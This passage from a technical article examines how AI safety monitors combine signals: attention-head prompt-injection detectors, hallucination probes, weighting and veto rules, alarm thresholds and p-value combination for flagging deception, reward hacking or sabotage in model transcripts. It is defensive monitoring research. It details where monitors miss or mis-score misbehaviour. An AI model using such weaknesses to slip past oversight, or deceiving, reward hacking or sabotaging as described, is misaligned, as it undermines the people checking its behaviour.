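|---|---|---|
| deepset | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| LLMail-Inject | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| AgentDojo | 0.62 | 0.94 |

Equal weights perform better than fitted weights on three of the four datasets, although the difference on InjecAgent is negligible. On AgentDojo, equal weights perform little better than chance, while fitted weights perform very well.

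The reason seems to be that attention to the user's instruction rises in some heads during an attack and falls in others. In Qwen2 1.5B, the smallest model, this attention increased in 41.7% of heads during AgentDojo attacks, and these heads held 27% of the total squared weight. On the other datasets, such heads held less than 4%. Averaging all heads equally would let the increases and decreases cancel. Attention Tracker avoids this by discarding the heads where attention increases, but it also loses the information they carry.

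AttnDA differs from Attention Tracker both in which heads it uses and in how it weights them, so comparing their scores doesn't show which change helped. Kawasaki and Lee also tested a variant that weights each head by the difference between its two means and ignores the variances. For Qwen2 on AgentDojo, Attention Tracker scored 0.44, this variant 0.83 and AttnDA 0.88. Most of the improvement therefore came from using more heads with the correct sign, and only a little from including the variances in the weights.

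### What happens on other data

Fitted weights lose much of their advantage when the training cases come from a different dataset. On AgentDojo, AttnDA scored only 0.62 to 0.65 after training on any of the other three datasets, while Attention Tracker scored 0.53 to 0.62. Averaged over all 12 pairs of different training and test sets, AttnDA scored 0.79 and Attention Tracker scored 0.75.

AgentDojo's weights also differ from those of the other datasets. Kawasaki and Lee measured the cosine similarity between sets of weights for Qwen2. This similarity is 1 when two sets are proportional and 0 when they are orthogonal. Weights from two random resamples of AgentDojo had an average similarity of 0.80, while the similarity between weights from AgentDojo and the other datasets was 0.06 to 0.17.

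More elaborate fitting made the problem worse. AttnDA treats each head separately, whereas the full version of Fisher's method also takes account of how every pair of heads varies together. In principle this is an improvement, since it corrects for duplicate heads. Kawasaki and Lee trained four versions for Qwen2 on AgentDojo:

| What the weights take into account | AgentDojo | deepset | LLMail-Inject | InjecAgent |
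|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means only | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.74 |
| Each head's variance as well (AttnDA) | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Correlations within each layer as well | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Correlations between all heads | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

Both versions with correlations beat AttnDA on AgentDojo but did worse than chance on InjecAgent. Qwen2 has 336 heads, so the full version has to estimate more than 56,000 variances and covariances, but AgentDojo had only 51 samples for training and testing combined. Many of the estimated correlations must therefore be sampling noise.

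The same 51 samples limit the main result. Kawasaki and Lee used only two parts of AgentDojo because their hardware had limited memory. Resampling the test cases gave a 95% interval of about 0.84 to 1.00 for AttnDA's average on AgentDojo, well above Attention Tracker's 0.62, so the advantage is probably real. But the interval doesn't include the uncertainty from the small training set. For detectors trained on AgentDojo and tested elsewhere, Attention Tracker's averages fell inside AttnDA's intervals. About a quarter of the AgentDojo heads had no stable sign across resamples, so it's hard to conclude much from an individual head's weight.

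### Signals that disappear in an average

Attention Tracker fails on AgentDojo partly because it drops useful heads, but keeping all heads at equal weight can be just as bad. If three heads out of 1,024 each shift by 0.30 during an attack and the rest don't change, the average over all heads shifts by less than 0.001. With Llama 3 8B on the deepset dataset, Hung and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.821 by averaging all heads, 0.986 by averaging the best 0.3% (about three heads), and 0.869 by keeping only the best 0.1% (about one head).

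The same pattern appears in hallucination detectors, which look for false or unsupported statements in a model's output. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Llama 3.1 8B wrongly wrote that Henry VIII holds a falcon in a portrait. One attention head in the 29th layer normally attended strongly to the preceding token, but that attention dropped sharply at "falcon". Across many answers, a selected head clearly separated correct answers from incorrect ones, while averaging over all the heads in the layer largely hid the difference.

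Vazhentsev and colleagues choose the attention head in each layer that attends most to the preceding token, which requires no labels. They added this rule to an existing detector and measured how much the quality of the remaining answers rose when the detector discarded the most doubtful ones. On a scale where 0 is no better than discarding at random, the average score over 12 datasets rose from 0.101 to 0.144. Scores improved on nine datasets but fell from 0.117 to −0.043 on one set of conversation summaries, so the rule doesn't suit every task.

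Fitting the weights to labelled data can bring a larger gain. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) combined an attention measure over heads and layers without any fitting, and compared the result with the same kind of measure weighted by logistic regression. The fitted version had a higher AUROC in all 28 combinations of model and dataset, by 0.04 to 0.15. The training and test answers always came from the same dataset, which is the most favourable condition for fitted weights. A related probe needed only 1% to 4% of its features when trained with a penalty for using more.

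Sometimes it is better to keep more heads. *AggTruth* (Matys, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025) trained detectors to find statements that contradict a supplied text, and usually got the best results with around half of the heads or more. A Llama 2 detector trained on question answering scored 0.73 on new questions with all heads and 0.72 with about half of them. On one set of news summaries, a task it had not seen, keeping about half the heads raised its score from 0.58 to 0.67. When a detector was trained on summaries and tested on questions, a similar cut lowered the score slightly on every test.

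Matys and colleagues also show that a fitted classifier can fail on data unlike its training set. They trained one on the activations of Gemma 2 9B's last layer, using answers from one summary dataset. It scored 0.995 on held-out answers from that dataset, but only 0.32 and 0.48 on two sets of questions. A classifier based on attention scored 0.74 on the held-out summaries and 0.75 and 0.63 on the questions. A builder with only the summary data would have picked the first classifier, even though it did worse on both sets of questions.

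### When fitted weights earn their place

A small calculation shows how much there is to gain. Suppose that the signals are independent and standardised, and that each has a bell-shaped distribution. Let d be the distance between a signal's harmful and harmless averages, in standard deviations. The best possible weights are proportional to d, and the AUROC of any weighted sum follows from its own separation D:

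AUROC = Φ(D / √2), where D = √(Σd²) for the best weights and D = Σd / √n for equal weights

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and n is the number of signals.

| Signals | Equal weights | Best weights |
|---|---|---|
| Two equally good (d = 1 and 1) | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| One half as good (d = 1 and 0.5) | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| One reversed (d = 1 and −1) | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Three good (d = 1) among 97 useless | 0.58 | 0.89 |

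If the signals are all reasonably good and point the same way, perfect weights do almost no better than equal ones, and weights estimated from a small sample could easily do worse. Perfect weights help a lot when some signals are reversed or most are useless. Even then, a builder can get much of the gain by flipping the reversed signals, dropping the useless ones, and weighting the rest equally. In the last row, equal weights on the three good signals would also reach 0.89.

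The corrected equal average is therefore the right baseline for judging fitted weights. A dozen hand-picked probes will usually resemble the first two rows, while a thousand attention heads resemble the last two. With that many heads, it is hard to avoid using some labels, if only to choose the heads and their signs.

The labels have to come from the setting where the detector will run, or a very similar one, as the drop from 0.94 to 0.65 or less on AgentDojo shows. A team with few labels should estimate as little as possible from them, perhaps one weight per signal and no correlations. It should then compare the fitted weights with the corrected equal average on a dataset not used for fitting, at the threshold it intends to use. If the two perform about equally well, equal weights are the better choice because they are easier to explain and less likely to fail when the data changes.

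The builder of an index can use labels to fit the weights within each block of signals, such as three deception probes, because people can check which transcripts contain deception. Labels don't measure how bad deception is compared with reward hacking, so the builder has to choose the weights between blocks by judgement, and should publish the tipping points that follow from them.

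## Deciding how far one signal may offset another

Compensability is the extent to which a good value on one signal can offset a bad value on another. The weighted average allows this offsetting, so an expert who thinks that no improvement on the deception signal could make up for serious reward hacking needs a different formula.

da Silva Vieira and colleagues sort rules into three classes by their rate of substitution. This is how much one signal has to improve to cancel a small worsening in another and leave the score unchanged.

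| Compensability | Rate of substitution | Example for risk scores |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The same at every level | Arithmetic mean |
| Partial | Rises as the bad signal gets worse | Root mean square |
| None | No improvement elsewhere is enough | Maximum, or a veto |

The meaning of a weight also depends on the class of rule. Corrente, Greco and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Explainable and Interpretable Composite Indicator Based on Decision Rules* that weights act as exchange rates only in a compensatory rule and measure importance in a non-compensatory one. In a weighted majority vote, for example, a signal with a weight of 0.40 has 40% of the votes, however much the two models differ on it.

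### One formula from the average to the maximum

The generalised mean covers most of this range with a single exponent, p:

Mₚ = (w₁x₁ᵖ + w₂x₂ᵖ + … + wₙxₙᵖ)^(1/p), with weights that add up to 1

At p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean, and at p = 2 it is the root mean square. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the signals together, each raised to the power of its weight. For very large p it approaches the largest signal, and for very negative p it approaches the smallest.

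For risk scores, where high is bad, a larger p makes the rule stricter. To cancel a small rise in signal j, signal k has to fall by this many times as much:

(wⱼ / wₖ) · (xⱼ / xₖ)ᵖ⁻¹

Model A from the earlier examples has readings of 0.10 for deception, 0.20 for evaluation awareness, 0.20 for the attention-head score and 0.90 for reward hacking. Model B has 0.40 on everything, so its score is 0.40 at every p. With equal weights, A's score changes like this:

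| p | Score of A | Looks safer | Fall in A's deception reading that cancels a rise of 0.01 in reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | A | 0.01 |
| 1.39 | 0.40 | Neither | 0.025 |
| 2 | 0.47 | B | More than the whole reading |
| 5 | 0.68 | B | More than the whole reading |
| Maximum | 0.90 | B | No fall is enough |

The verdict switches to B near p = 1.4, which is close to the ordinary average and far from the maximum. A developer also has good reason to stop short of the maximum, because it gives the same score to a model with one reading of 0.90 and a model with four such readings.

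Few experts have an opinion about the exponent p, but they can say how bad a profile looks. A builder can show them A's four readings and ask what reading would worry them equally if all four signals had it. An answer of 0.35 implies the plain average (p = 1), and 0.60 implies a p of about 3.4.

If the answers differ widely, the builder can report both ends of the range. Garcia-Bernabeu and Hilario-Caballero (2021), in *Monitoring Multidimensional Phenomena with a Multicriteria Composite Performance Interval Approach*, do this for the recycling and waste policies of 28 European countries. They measure how far each country is from an ideal, once with full compensation and once with none, and treat a wide interval as a sign of imbalance. They suggest ranking by the compensatory end while also checking the width. For the two models, a similar interval would run from 0.35 to 0.90 for A and would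 be 0.40 at both ends for B. Ranking them this way in a safety report would put A first, and a hurried reader could easily miss the width of its interval.

### Which way the scale points

Many builders turn risks into safety scores by subtracting each from 1, so that higher is better. A's readings become 0.90, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.10, and B's become 0.60. The information is the same, but now strictness grows as p falls, towards the minimum. A rule with the same name can therefore give opposite verdicts:

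| Rule | Risk score of A (B: 0.40, lower is safer) | Looks safer | Safety score of A (B: 0.60, higher is safer) | Looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.10 | A | 0.10 | B |
| Geometric mean | 0.245 | A | 0.49 | B |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.35 | A | 0.65 | A |
| Root mean square (p = 2) | 0.47 | B | 0.72 | A |
| Maximum | 0.90 | B | 0.90 | A |

Only the arithmetic mean gives the same verdict whether high scores are good or bad. The geometric mean causes the most trouble in practice because it has a reputation for limiting compensation, which comes from country indices where high scores are good. On risk scores, where high is bad, it makes compensation easier. If A's reward hacking score rises from 0.90 to 0.99, a fall in deception from 0.10 to 0.091 is enough to cancel the increase. A single zero makes the whole score zero, so a broken deception probe that always reads 0 would give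 any model a perfect result.

United Nations indices use different exponents for achievements and deprivations. The Human Development Index combines achievements with a geometric mean, which is a generalised mean with an exponent of 0. The Human Poverty Index combined deprivations using an exponent above 1, according to *CES function, generalised mean and Human Poverty Index*. A safety team that copies a formula from another field should first check whether higher values are good or bad in that formula, and should state this whenever it states the exponent.

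Two less familiar rules in the review by da Silva Vieira and colleagues rank B slightly ahead of A. The Adjusted Mazziotta–Pareto Index, which Italian official statistics use, puts every reading on a scale from 70 to 130. It then averages the readings and subtracts a penalty for imbalance, which is their variance divided by their mean. This gives safety scores of 105.6 for A and 106.0 for B. When the readings measure risk, the rule adds the penalty instead, giving 95.1 for A and 94.0 for B. B is still ahead, since a lower risk score is better.

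The Multidimensional Synthesis Indicator is stricter for models with lower average safety scores. It equals 1 minus the generalised mean of the risks, where the exponent p is 1 divided by the model's average safety score. A's average is 0.65, so p is 1.54 and A scores 0.58 against B's 0.60. A model with an average of 0.25 would have a p of 4, which leaves much less room to offset its worst reading. This is attractive for safety, but a rule whose exponent differs from model to model will be hard to check by hand.

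### Veto rules

A veto rule makes one signal decisive once it passes its limit. A developer might hold back any model with a reading above 0.80, for example, and compare the rest by their averages. Model A would fail on reward hacking despite its low deception reading.

The veto has to act on the final score or the decision. Some builders apply it during scaling instead, by giving a failed signal a safety score of zero. This has little effect on an arithmetic mean. A's reward-hacking score drops from 0.10 to 0, but its average drops only from 0.65 to 0.625, so it still looks safer than B.

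A score of exactly zero on any signal makes the geometric mean of the safety scores zero, so it works as a veto, but a score just above zero does not. Under min-max scaling over the observed models, zero means only that a model is the worst of those observed on that signal. A is the worse of the two on reward hacking and B is worse on everything else, so both geometric means are zero and can't show which model is safer. For this reason, da Silva Vieira and colleagues recommend setting limits explicitly instead of taking them from the scaling.

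They also recommend giving a unit that fails a limit the lowest score and keeping it in the ranking. Removing it could reward failing on purpose, because the unit would no longer be compared with the others. They recommend publishing each limit along with the result calculated without it, so that readers can see how much the limit affects the result.

A veto also lets a small difference in a reading decide the outcome. A reading of 0.79 passes and 0.81 fails, although a probe's readings may vary by more than that between two samples of transcripts. Each extra veto also adds false alarms, which have to be considered when choosing alarm thresholds.

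### Comparing models in pairs

Outranking methods test whether one model is at least as good as another without first giving each a score. ELECTRE is a family of such methods. In its versions with a veto, the first model counts as at least as good only if the signals on which it is no worse carry enough of the total weight and it is not much worse on any single signal.

Suppose the required weight is 70% and the veto applies to any gap above 0.30. With equal weights, A is no worse than B on 75% of the weight, but the veto rules it out because its reward-hacking reading is 0.50 higher. B is no worse than A on only 25% of the weight, so neither model outranks the other. That describes the two models fairly, but it doesn't help someone who has to release one of them. Raising the veto threshold to 0.60 would let A outrank B, so the choice of threshold matters as much as the choice of p.

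PROMETHEE, another outranking family, has no veto. It converts each gap into a degree of preference between 0 and 1 and adds up the results. If a gap of 0.20 or more counts as full preference, A's small advantage on evaluation awareness cancels B's large one on reward hacking, and A wins by 0.75 to 0.25. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues know of no official composite indicator that uses either family.

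Ordinal rules go further and use only the order of the models on each signal. The Copeland score counts how many models a given model beats on a majority of signals and subtracts the number that beat it. The Kemeny–Young method picks the ranking that agrees with the most signal-by-signal comparisons. These rules are non-compensatory in the strict sense, since no improvement on one signal can change the result on another. They still don't protect against a severe failure because, as with the majority voting described under Arrow's theorem, a loss by 0.01 counts the same as a loss by 0.50.

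Da Silva Vieira and colleagues invented a data set of ten countries and five indicators to test such rules. Country C has the worst values on both environmental indicators, but it beats four other countries on all or most of the social ones, so Copeland and Kemeny–Young both place it sixth. The arithmetic mean, which allows full compensation, places it eighth. A builder who chose an ordinal rule for its "non-compensatory" label would therefore be more lenient towards country C than one who took the average.

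### A hospital score with a total and a trigger

Hospitals have tested a mixed rule on a large scale. Britain's National Early Warning Score, now in its second version (NEWS2), gives a patient points for six vital signs and for the use of extra oxygen. In the Royal College of Physicians' *The NEWS scoring system* (2017), each vital sign can score up to 3 points and oxygen scores 2. Staff add up the points, but a score of 3 on any one sign also triggers a response by itself. The thresholds come from the Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017), and the responses from its *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017):

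| Result | Clinical risk | Minimum monitoring | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total of 0 | Low | Every 12 hours | Routine monitoring |
| Total of 1–4 | Low | Every 4–6 hours | A nurse assesses the patient |
| 3 on any one sign | Low to medium | Every hour | The patient's medical team reviews the case |
| Total of 5–6 | Medium | Every hour | Urgent assessment by staff trained in acute illness |
| Total of 7 or more | High | Continuous | Emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills |

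A patient with a systolic blood pressure of 88 and no other abnormal sign scores only 3 in total, but the single-sign trigger still alerts the medical team. Another patient has a breathing rate of 22, oxygen saturation of 95%, a pulse of 95 and a temperature of 38.5°C. None of these is extreme, but they score 2, 1, 1 and 1, and the total of 5 triggers an urgent assessment. A rule based only on the worst sign would miss the second patient.

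The first version of the National Early Warning Score, from 2012, treated a score of 3 on one vital sign as equal to a total of 5. The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) explains that new evidence led the College to lower the priority of the single-sign trigger. As part of that evidence, *Aggregate National Early Warning Score (NEWS) values are more important*, by Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues, examined 942,887 sets of observations from Portsmouth hospitals to see which patients died, had a cardiac arrest or unexpectedly went to intensive care within 24 hours.

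| Doctor called for | Calls per day | Bad outcomes detected per day | Share detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A total of 5 or more | 220 | 2.99 | 93.6% |
| A total of 5 or more, or a 3 on any sign | 307 | 3.08 | 96.3% |

The single-sign trigger increased the workload by 40% and the number of cases detected by 3%, or roughly 1,000 extra calls for each extra case. The extra detections reduced the share of cases missed from 6.4% to 3.7%. Whether that is worth 87 more calls a day depends on what else the doctors would do with the time.

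A total of 3 from one sign carried only about a quarter of the risk of a total of 5. Jarvis and colleagues conclude that the limits for single signs were too mild and suggest more extreme ones that would match the risk at a total of 5. They also warn that staff could call for help whenever they were worried. If staff did so more often for patients with one alarming sign, earlier treatment may have made such signs look less dangerous than they are.

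*A single early warning signs (SEWS) system for recognizing clinically deterioration* reports the opposite, that single-sign triggers outperformed the NEWS total. It attributes this partly to a lower threshold for calling the team. Lowering the threshold for the NEWS total would also catch more patients, so a fair comparison requires both rules to produce the same number of calls.

In a 2024 talk on *NEWS and the NHS*, Williams, who chaired the group that developed NEWS, described a high score on one sign as "Odd - Why?", a total of 5 as a concern and a total of 7 as a major concern. A safety monitor could similarly stop a reply when the total is high and send the transcript to a reviewer when one signal is extreme. With labelled transcripts, the builder can set each signal's limit at the level where the share of harmful cases matches the share at the total's threshold. For an index, the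 builder still has to set the limits by judgement.

Corrente and colleagues would replace sums with if-then rules, which use no weights. They illustrate this with the Glasgow Coma Scale, which adds up a patient's scores for eye opening, speech and movement, so that a point gained on one test makes up for a point lost on another. They derive a rule from 21 invented patients that anyone whose motor response is abnormal extension or worse is a severe case. This veto is easy to understand, but it isn't part of the scale. A patient with abnormal extension and top marks for eyes and speech would score 4 + 5 + 2 = 11, which is a moderate case on the scale, and another of the derived rules would class the same patient as mild. Such a patient may never turn up, but a builder who derives rules from a few dozen transcripts should still test them on profiles that the sample lacks.

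### Seventeen rules on ten invented countries

The examples so far suggest that almost any change of rule can reverse a conclusion. da Silva Vieira and colleagues tested this more broadly by applying 17 methods to their ten invented countries. They compared each ranking with that of the arithmetic mean using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen of the 16 other methods scored between 0.88 and 0.99. These are some of the results:

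| Method | Correlation with the arithmetic mean | Rank of country C | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1.00 | 8 | A |
| Geometric mean | 0.97 | 9.5 | A |
| Copeland, Kemeny–Young | 0.95 | 6 | A |
| Weighted mean with unequal weights | 0.92 | 10 | E |
| Minimum | 0.88 | 9.5 | B |
| PROMETHEE, same unequal weights | 0.75 | 9 | E |
| Best weights for each country | 0.56 | 7 | Four tied |
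| First principal component | 0.55 | 1 | C |

When high indicator values are good, the arithmetic mean allows full offsetting and the minimum allows none, yet switching from one to the other moved no country by more than two places. Changing the weights had about as much effect as changing the rule. PROMETHEE's low figure is partly due to its weights, since its correlation with the weighted mean that uses the same weights is 0.90.

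The largest shifts came from weights computed from the data. The first principal component gave the environmental indicators negative weights because they fell as the social ones rose. Country C's bad environmental values therefore raised its score, and it came first. The method in the row above gives each country the weights that make its own score as high as possible, so the indicators it does badly on can get zero weight. Country I, the worst of the ten on life expectancy, education and income, tied for first.

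Across the other methods, rankings changed most for countries C and I, the two with deliberately unbalanced profiles. C ranged from sixth to tenth and I from fifth to tenth, while the others moved by at most two or three places.

The choice of aggregation method therefore changes the conclusion only in some cases. If one model reads lower than another on every signal, neither a majority vote nor a generalised mean with positive weights can reverse their order. A reversal requires each model to read lower on at least one signal. It usually also requires one model's readings to be uneven and the two averages to be close. Models A and B meet all three conditions, and their averages differ by only 0.05. If B had read 0.60 on every signal, A would have stayed ahead until the exponent p reached about 3.4.

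Two methods can have highly correlated results and still put different countries first, which matters most to someone who only wants to know which country is best. Country A comes first under nine of the 17 methods and E under five. B comes first under the minimum, even though the minimum has a correlation of 0.88 with the arithmetic mean. The data are invented and cover ten cases, and da Silva Vieira and colleagues advise against interpreting differences in correlation below about 0.1. Their protocol for repeating the comparison on real data belongs with the other robustness checks.

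### Average and worst-case scores for 18 AI models

A public dashboard allows a similar check on real AI models, though it scores their visible behaviour rather than their internal signals. For *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks. They grouped the items under the four main risks in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control.

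Each model is tested on every item under four altered conditions, such as a paraphrase or a follow-up asking it to reconsider, and in one longer scenario that imitates real use. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is safer. Users can switch between the average score across these versions and a worst-case score, which averages the lowest score from each item.

| Model | Average | Worst case | Fall |
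|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.92 | 73.22 | 16.70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.70 | 65.35 | 18.35 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 83.52 | 65.94 | 17.58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.42 | 35.83 | 36.59 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.35 | 50.28 | 22.07 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 44.81 | 16.22 | 28.59 |

All 18 scores fall, by about 15 to 37 points, but the order hardly changes. Of the 153 pairs of models, only five swap places, and in each of those pairs the averages are less than 2.4 points apart. Two of the swaps involve Llama 3.1 8B. It looks about as safe as Gemma 4 31B on average but much less safe in the worst case, which is useful to know for anyone who might choose it for its average.

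Switching from the average score to the lowest score changes pass/fail decisions far more than it changes rankings. When the pass mark is 60, sixteen models pass on their average score and seven pass on their lowest. Part of this drop is automatic, because the lowest of five varying scores is below their average even for a model with no particular weakness. A pass mark chosen for one rule therefore can't be used for the other.

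Even the worst-case view lets good results on one item or risk offset bad results on another. Under it, Anthropic's models score 85.7 on weapons, 73.3 on cyberattacks, 75.4 on loss of control and 59.8 on manipulation, and their overall score of 73.5 is the mean of the four. Ranking the nine developers by their lowest category score instead would move Z.ai above xAI and Alibaba above Google, and leave the other five in place.

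Taking the lowest score also makes errors in the test matter more. A person who compared 96 altered items with the originals judged that 83% still tested the same harm, but only 67% of the manipulation items did. If rewording changes what an item requests, the lowest score may come entirely from that item, whereas averaging would reduce its effect.

The dashboard also has a slider for capability, on the view that a more capable model could do more damage. It combines the safety score s with a capability score c, also out of 100, in a weighted geometric mean:

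score = s¹⁻ʷ · (100 − c)ʷ

Higher is better for both parts, so this geometric mean does limit how far one can offset the other. Emmerson and colleagues report that moving the slider, w, can change the order of the models substantially. Suppose one model has a safety score of 80 and a capability of 60, and another has 60 and 20. The first looks safer until w reaches 0.29. At w = 0.5 the scores are 57 and 69, and even a perfect safety score would raise the first model only to 63. A user who wants to know how well a model behaves should leave the slider at zero.

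In a survey of 21 people who had tried the dashboard, 17 agreed that they could tell whether they were looking at an average or a worst case. Fourteen agreed that they understood how that choice could change the way a ranking is interpreted, but only 10 agreed that they understood what the score does not represent.

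## Setting an alarm threshold for many signals

Every veto or single-signal trigger adds false alarms, and the total rises quickly with the number of signals. Suppose a monitor flags a transcript when any of 100 independent signals fires, and each signal fires on 1% of harmless transcripts. The chance that a harmless transcript passes all 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the monitor flags the other 63%.

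To keep the overall false positive rate at α, each of k independent signals needs a much stricter limit:

false positive rate per signal = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/k)

For 100 signals and an overall false-alarm rate of 1%, this formula gives a per-signal rate of 0.01005%. The Bonferroni correction divides the overall rate α by the number of signals k, which gives 0.01%. If a signal is normally distributed on harmless transcripts, its alarm threshold rises from 2.33 to 3.72 standard deviations above the mean.

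The overall false-alarm rate depends on how the signals are correlated. With a 1% limit on each of the 100 signals, they flag 63% of harmless transcripts if they are independent, 9.6% if they form ten independent groups of ten duplicates, and 1% if all are duplicates. If no two signals ever raise a false alarm on the same transcript, they flag every harmless transcript. The Bonferroni correction keeps the overall rate at or below α in all these cases, but it can be needlessly strict. If all 100 signals are duplicates and a harmful transcript raises them by three standard deviations, a limit of 2.33 catches 75% of such transcripts, while the corrected limit of 3.72 catches 24%.

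The same arithmetic applies when a monitor checks an agent several times during one task. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that a 5% false positive rate per check becomes 40% over ten independent checks and 64% over twenty. A builder therefore needs to define the false positive rate for whatever an alarm interrupts, usually a whole task.

### P-values for signals

To apply one limit to signals with different distributions, a builder can convert each reading to a p-value, the probability that a harmless transcript would give a reading at least as high. It works like the percentile rank described earlier, but counts from the top. The builder can estimate it from a set of harmless transcripts without assuming a bell curve:

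p = (1 + number of harmless readings at least as high) / (1 + number of harmless readings)

If 4 of 999 harmless transcripts have readings at least as high as the new transcript's, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005. This does not mean the new transcript has a 0.5% chance of being harmless, because that chance also depends on how common harmful transcripts are.

With 999 harmless transcripts, p can never be lower than 0.001. The Bonferroni limit for 100 signals and an overall false-alarm rate of 1% is 0.0001, so no reading could trigger an alarm. The builder would need either at least 9,999 harmless transcripts or fewer signals, which is another reason to merge duplicate signals first.

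P-values can be computed without harmful examples, so they suit dangers that a developer has rarely or never seen. A few harmful examples are still worth using. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* reports that, with one to ten harmful examples, training on many harmless examples generally produces a better probe than training on an equal number.

### Five ways to combine p-values

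A rule for combining p-values tests the assumption that all k signals come from a harmless transcript. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (Reehorst and Schniter, 2025) describes the first four rules below. The harmonic mean appears in *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021).

| Rule | Combined result | Assumption about dependence |
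|---|---|---|
| Smallest p-value (Bonferroni) | k times the smallest p | None |
| Simes | The smallest value of k · p₍ᵢ₎ / i, where p₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest p | Independence or some forms of positive dependence |
| Fisher | −2 · Σ ln p, compared with a chi-square distribution with 2k degrees of freedom | Independence |
| Stouffer | Σ z / √k, compared with a standard bell curve | Independence |
| Harmonic mean | k / Σ (1/p) | Tolerates a good deal of dependence, but is only approximate |

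In Stouffer's rule, z is the number of standard deviations above the mean beyond which a fraction p of a bell curve lies, so p = 0.05 gives z = 1.64. Simes' rule also works however the signals depend on one another if the builder multiplies its result by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, where k is the number of signals. That factor is 2.08 for four signals and 5.19 for 100.

Two invented transcripts have four signals each. Transcript X has one very unusual reading, with p-values of 0.002, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60. In transcript Y, all four p-values are 0.05.

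| Rule | Combined p-value of X | Combined p-value of Y |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest p-value | 0.008 | 0.20 |
| Simes | 0.008 | 0.05 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.008 | 0.05 |
| Fisher | 0.034 | 0.002 |
| Stouffer | 0.075 | 0.0005 |

At a threshold of 0.01, the top three rules flag only X, while Fisher's and Stouffer's rules flag only Y. But if Y's four signals are duplicates, they are really one reading with p = 0.05, and Stouffer's combined p-value is a hundred times too small.

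Weak correlations also matter when there are many signals. If every pair among 100 signals has a correlation of 0.1, the variance of Stouffer's statistic is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9 instead of 1. A threshold meant to flag 1% of harmless transcripts then flags 24%.

The builder can avoid this problem by treating the output of any of these formulas as a score, computing it on harmless transcripts, and setting the limit at the value that only 1% of the transcripts exceed. These scores already reflect any correlations between the signals, so the builder doesn't have to model them separately.

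### A few strong signals or many weak ones

Suppose that 100 independent signals each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on harmless transcripts. One monitor adds the signals and divides the sum by √100, as in Stouffer's rule, and another takes the highest signal. For each monitor to have an overall false positive rate of 1%, the alarm threshold must be 2.33 for the first and 3.72 for the second.

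| Signals that misbehaviour raises | Rise in each, in standard deviations | Sum detects | Maximum detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.7% | 61% |
| 10 | 2 | 37% | 36% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 95% | 4% |

When one signal rises by 4, the sum of all 100 divided by √100 rises by only 0.4. The alarm threshold for this statistic is 2.33, so it detects the change barely more often than its 1% false alarm rate. When all 100 signals rise by 0.4, the statistic rises by 4 and nearly always exceeds its threshold, but few individual signals come near their threshold of 3.72.

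The right rule therefore depends on whether misbehaviour shows up in few signals or many. Reehorst and Schniter explain why no single rule is best in every case. The best weights, as calculated earlier, are proportional to how far misbehaviour raises each signal, so different patterns of rises need different weights.

Their compromise estimates each signal's rise from the transcript, assuming it is at least some small amount ε. With the score written so that higher is more worrying, a signal with a reading z of at least ε adds z²/2, and one with a lower reading adds εz − ε²/2. Squaring gives extreme readings extra influence, but several moderate ones can still add up. In tests on detecting unfamiliar images, this rule beat Fisher's, Stouffer's and Simes' methods, as well as using the smallest p-value.

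A builder can also run both alarms and split the allowed false positive rate equally between them. With limits of 0.5% each, the pair catches about 55% of cases in which one signal rises by 4, and about 92% of those in which all 100 rise by 0.4. These rates are 6 and 3 points lower, respectively, than those of the better rule alone, which is a small loss for not having to guess the pattern.

The 95% detection rate in the table depends heavily on the signals being independent. If every pair of signals has a correlation of 0.1 and the builder adjusts the sum's limit to keep false positives at 1%, detection drops from 95% to 13%. Adding more weak signals of the same kind therefore soon stops helping.

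This suggests averaging signals that are likely to rise together, such as readings of one property at several layers or from several similar probes. A transcript may show only one of deception, reward hacking and sabotage, so the corrected maximum is the safer way to combine their scores. It also prevents a low score for one danger from offsetting a high score for another.

### What experiments found

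Much of the early work on combining p-values inside neural networks was on image classifiers. In 2021, Raghuram and colleagues calculated a p-value for each layer and each pair of layers, then combined them, mainly with Fisher's rule. They noted that the rule assumes the p-values are independent, which those from layers of one network are not. They set the alarm threshold using final scores on normal images, so the correlations could not inflate the false positive rate on such images. The method beat five others in almost all tests on images altered by an attacker. On unfamiliar images, it lost to a method trained on examples of outliers.

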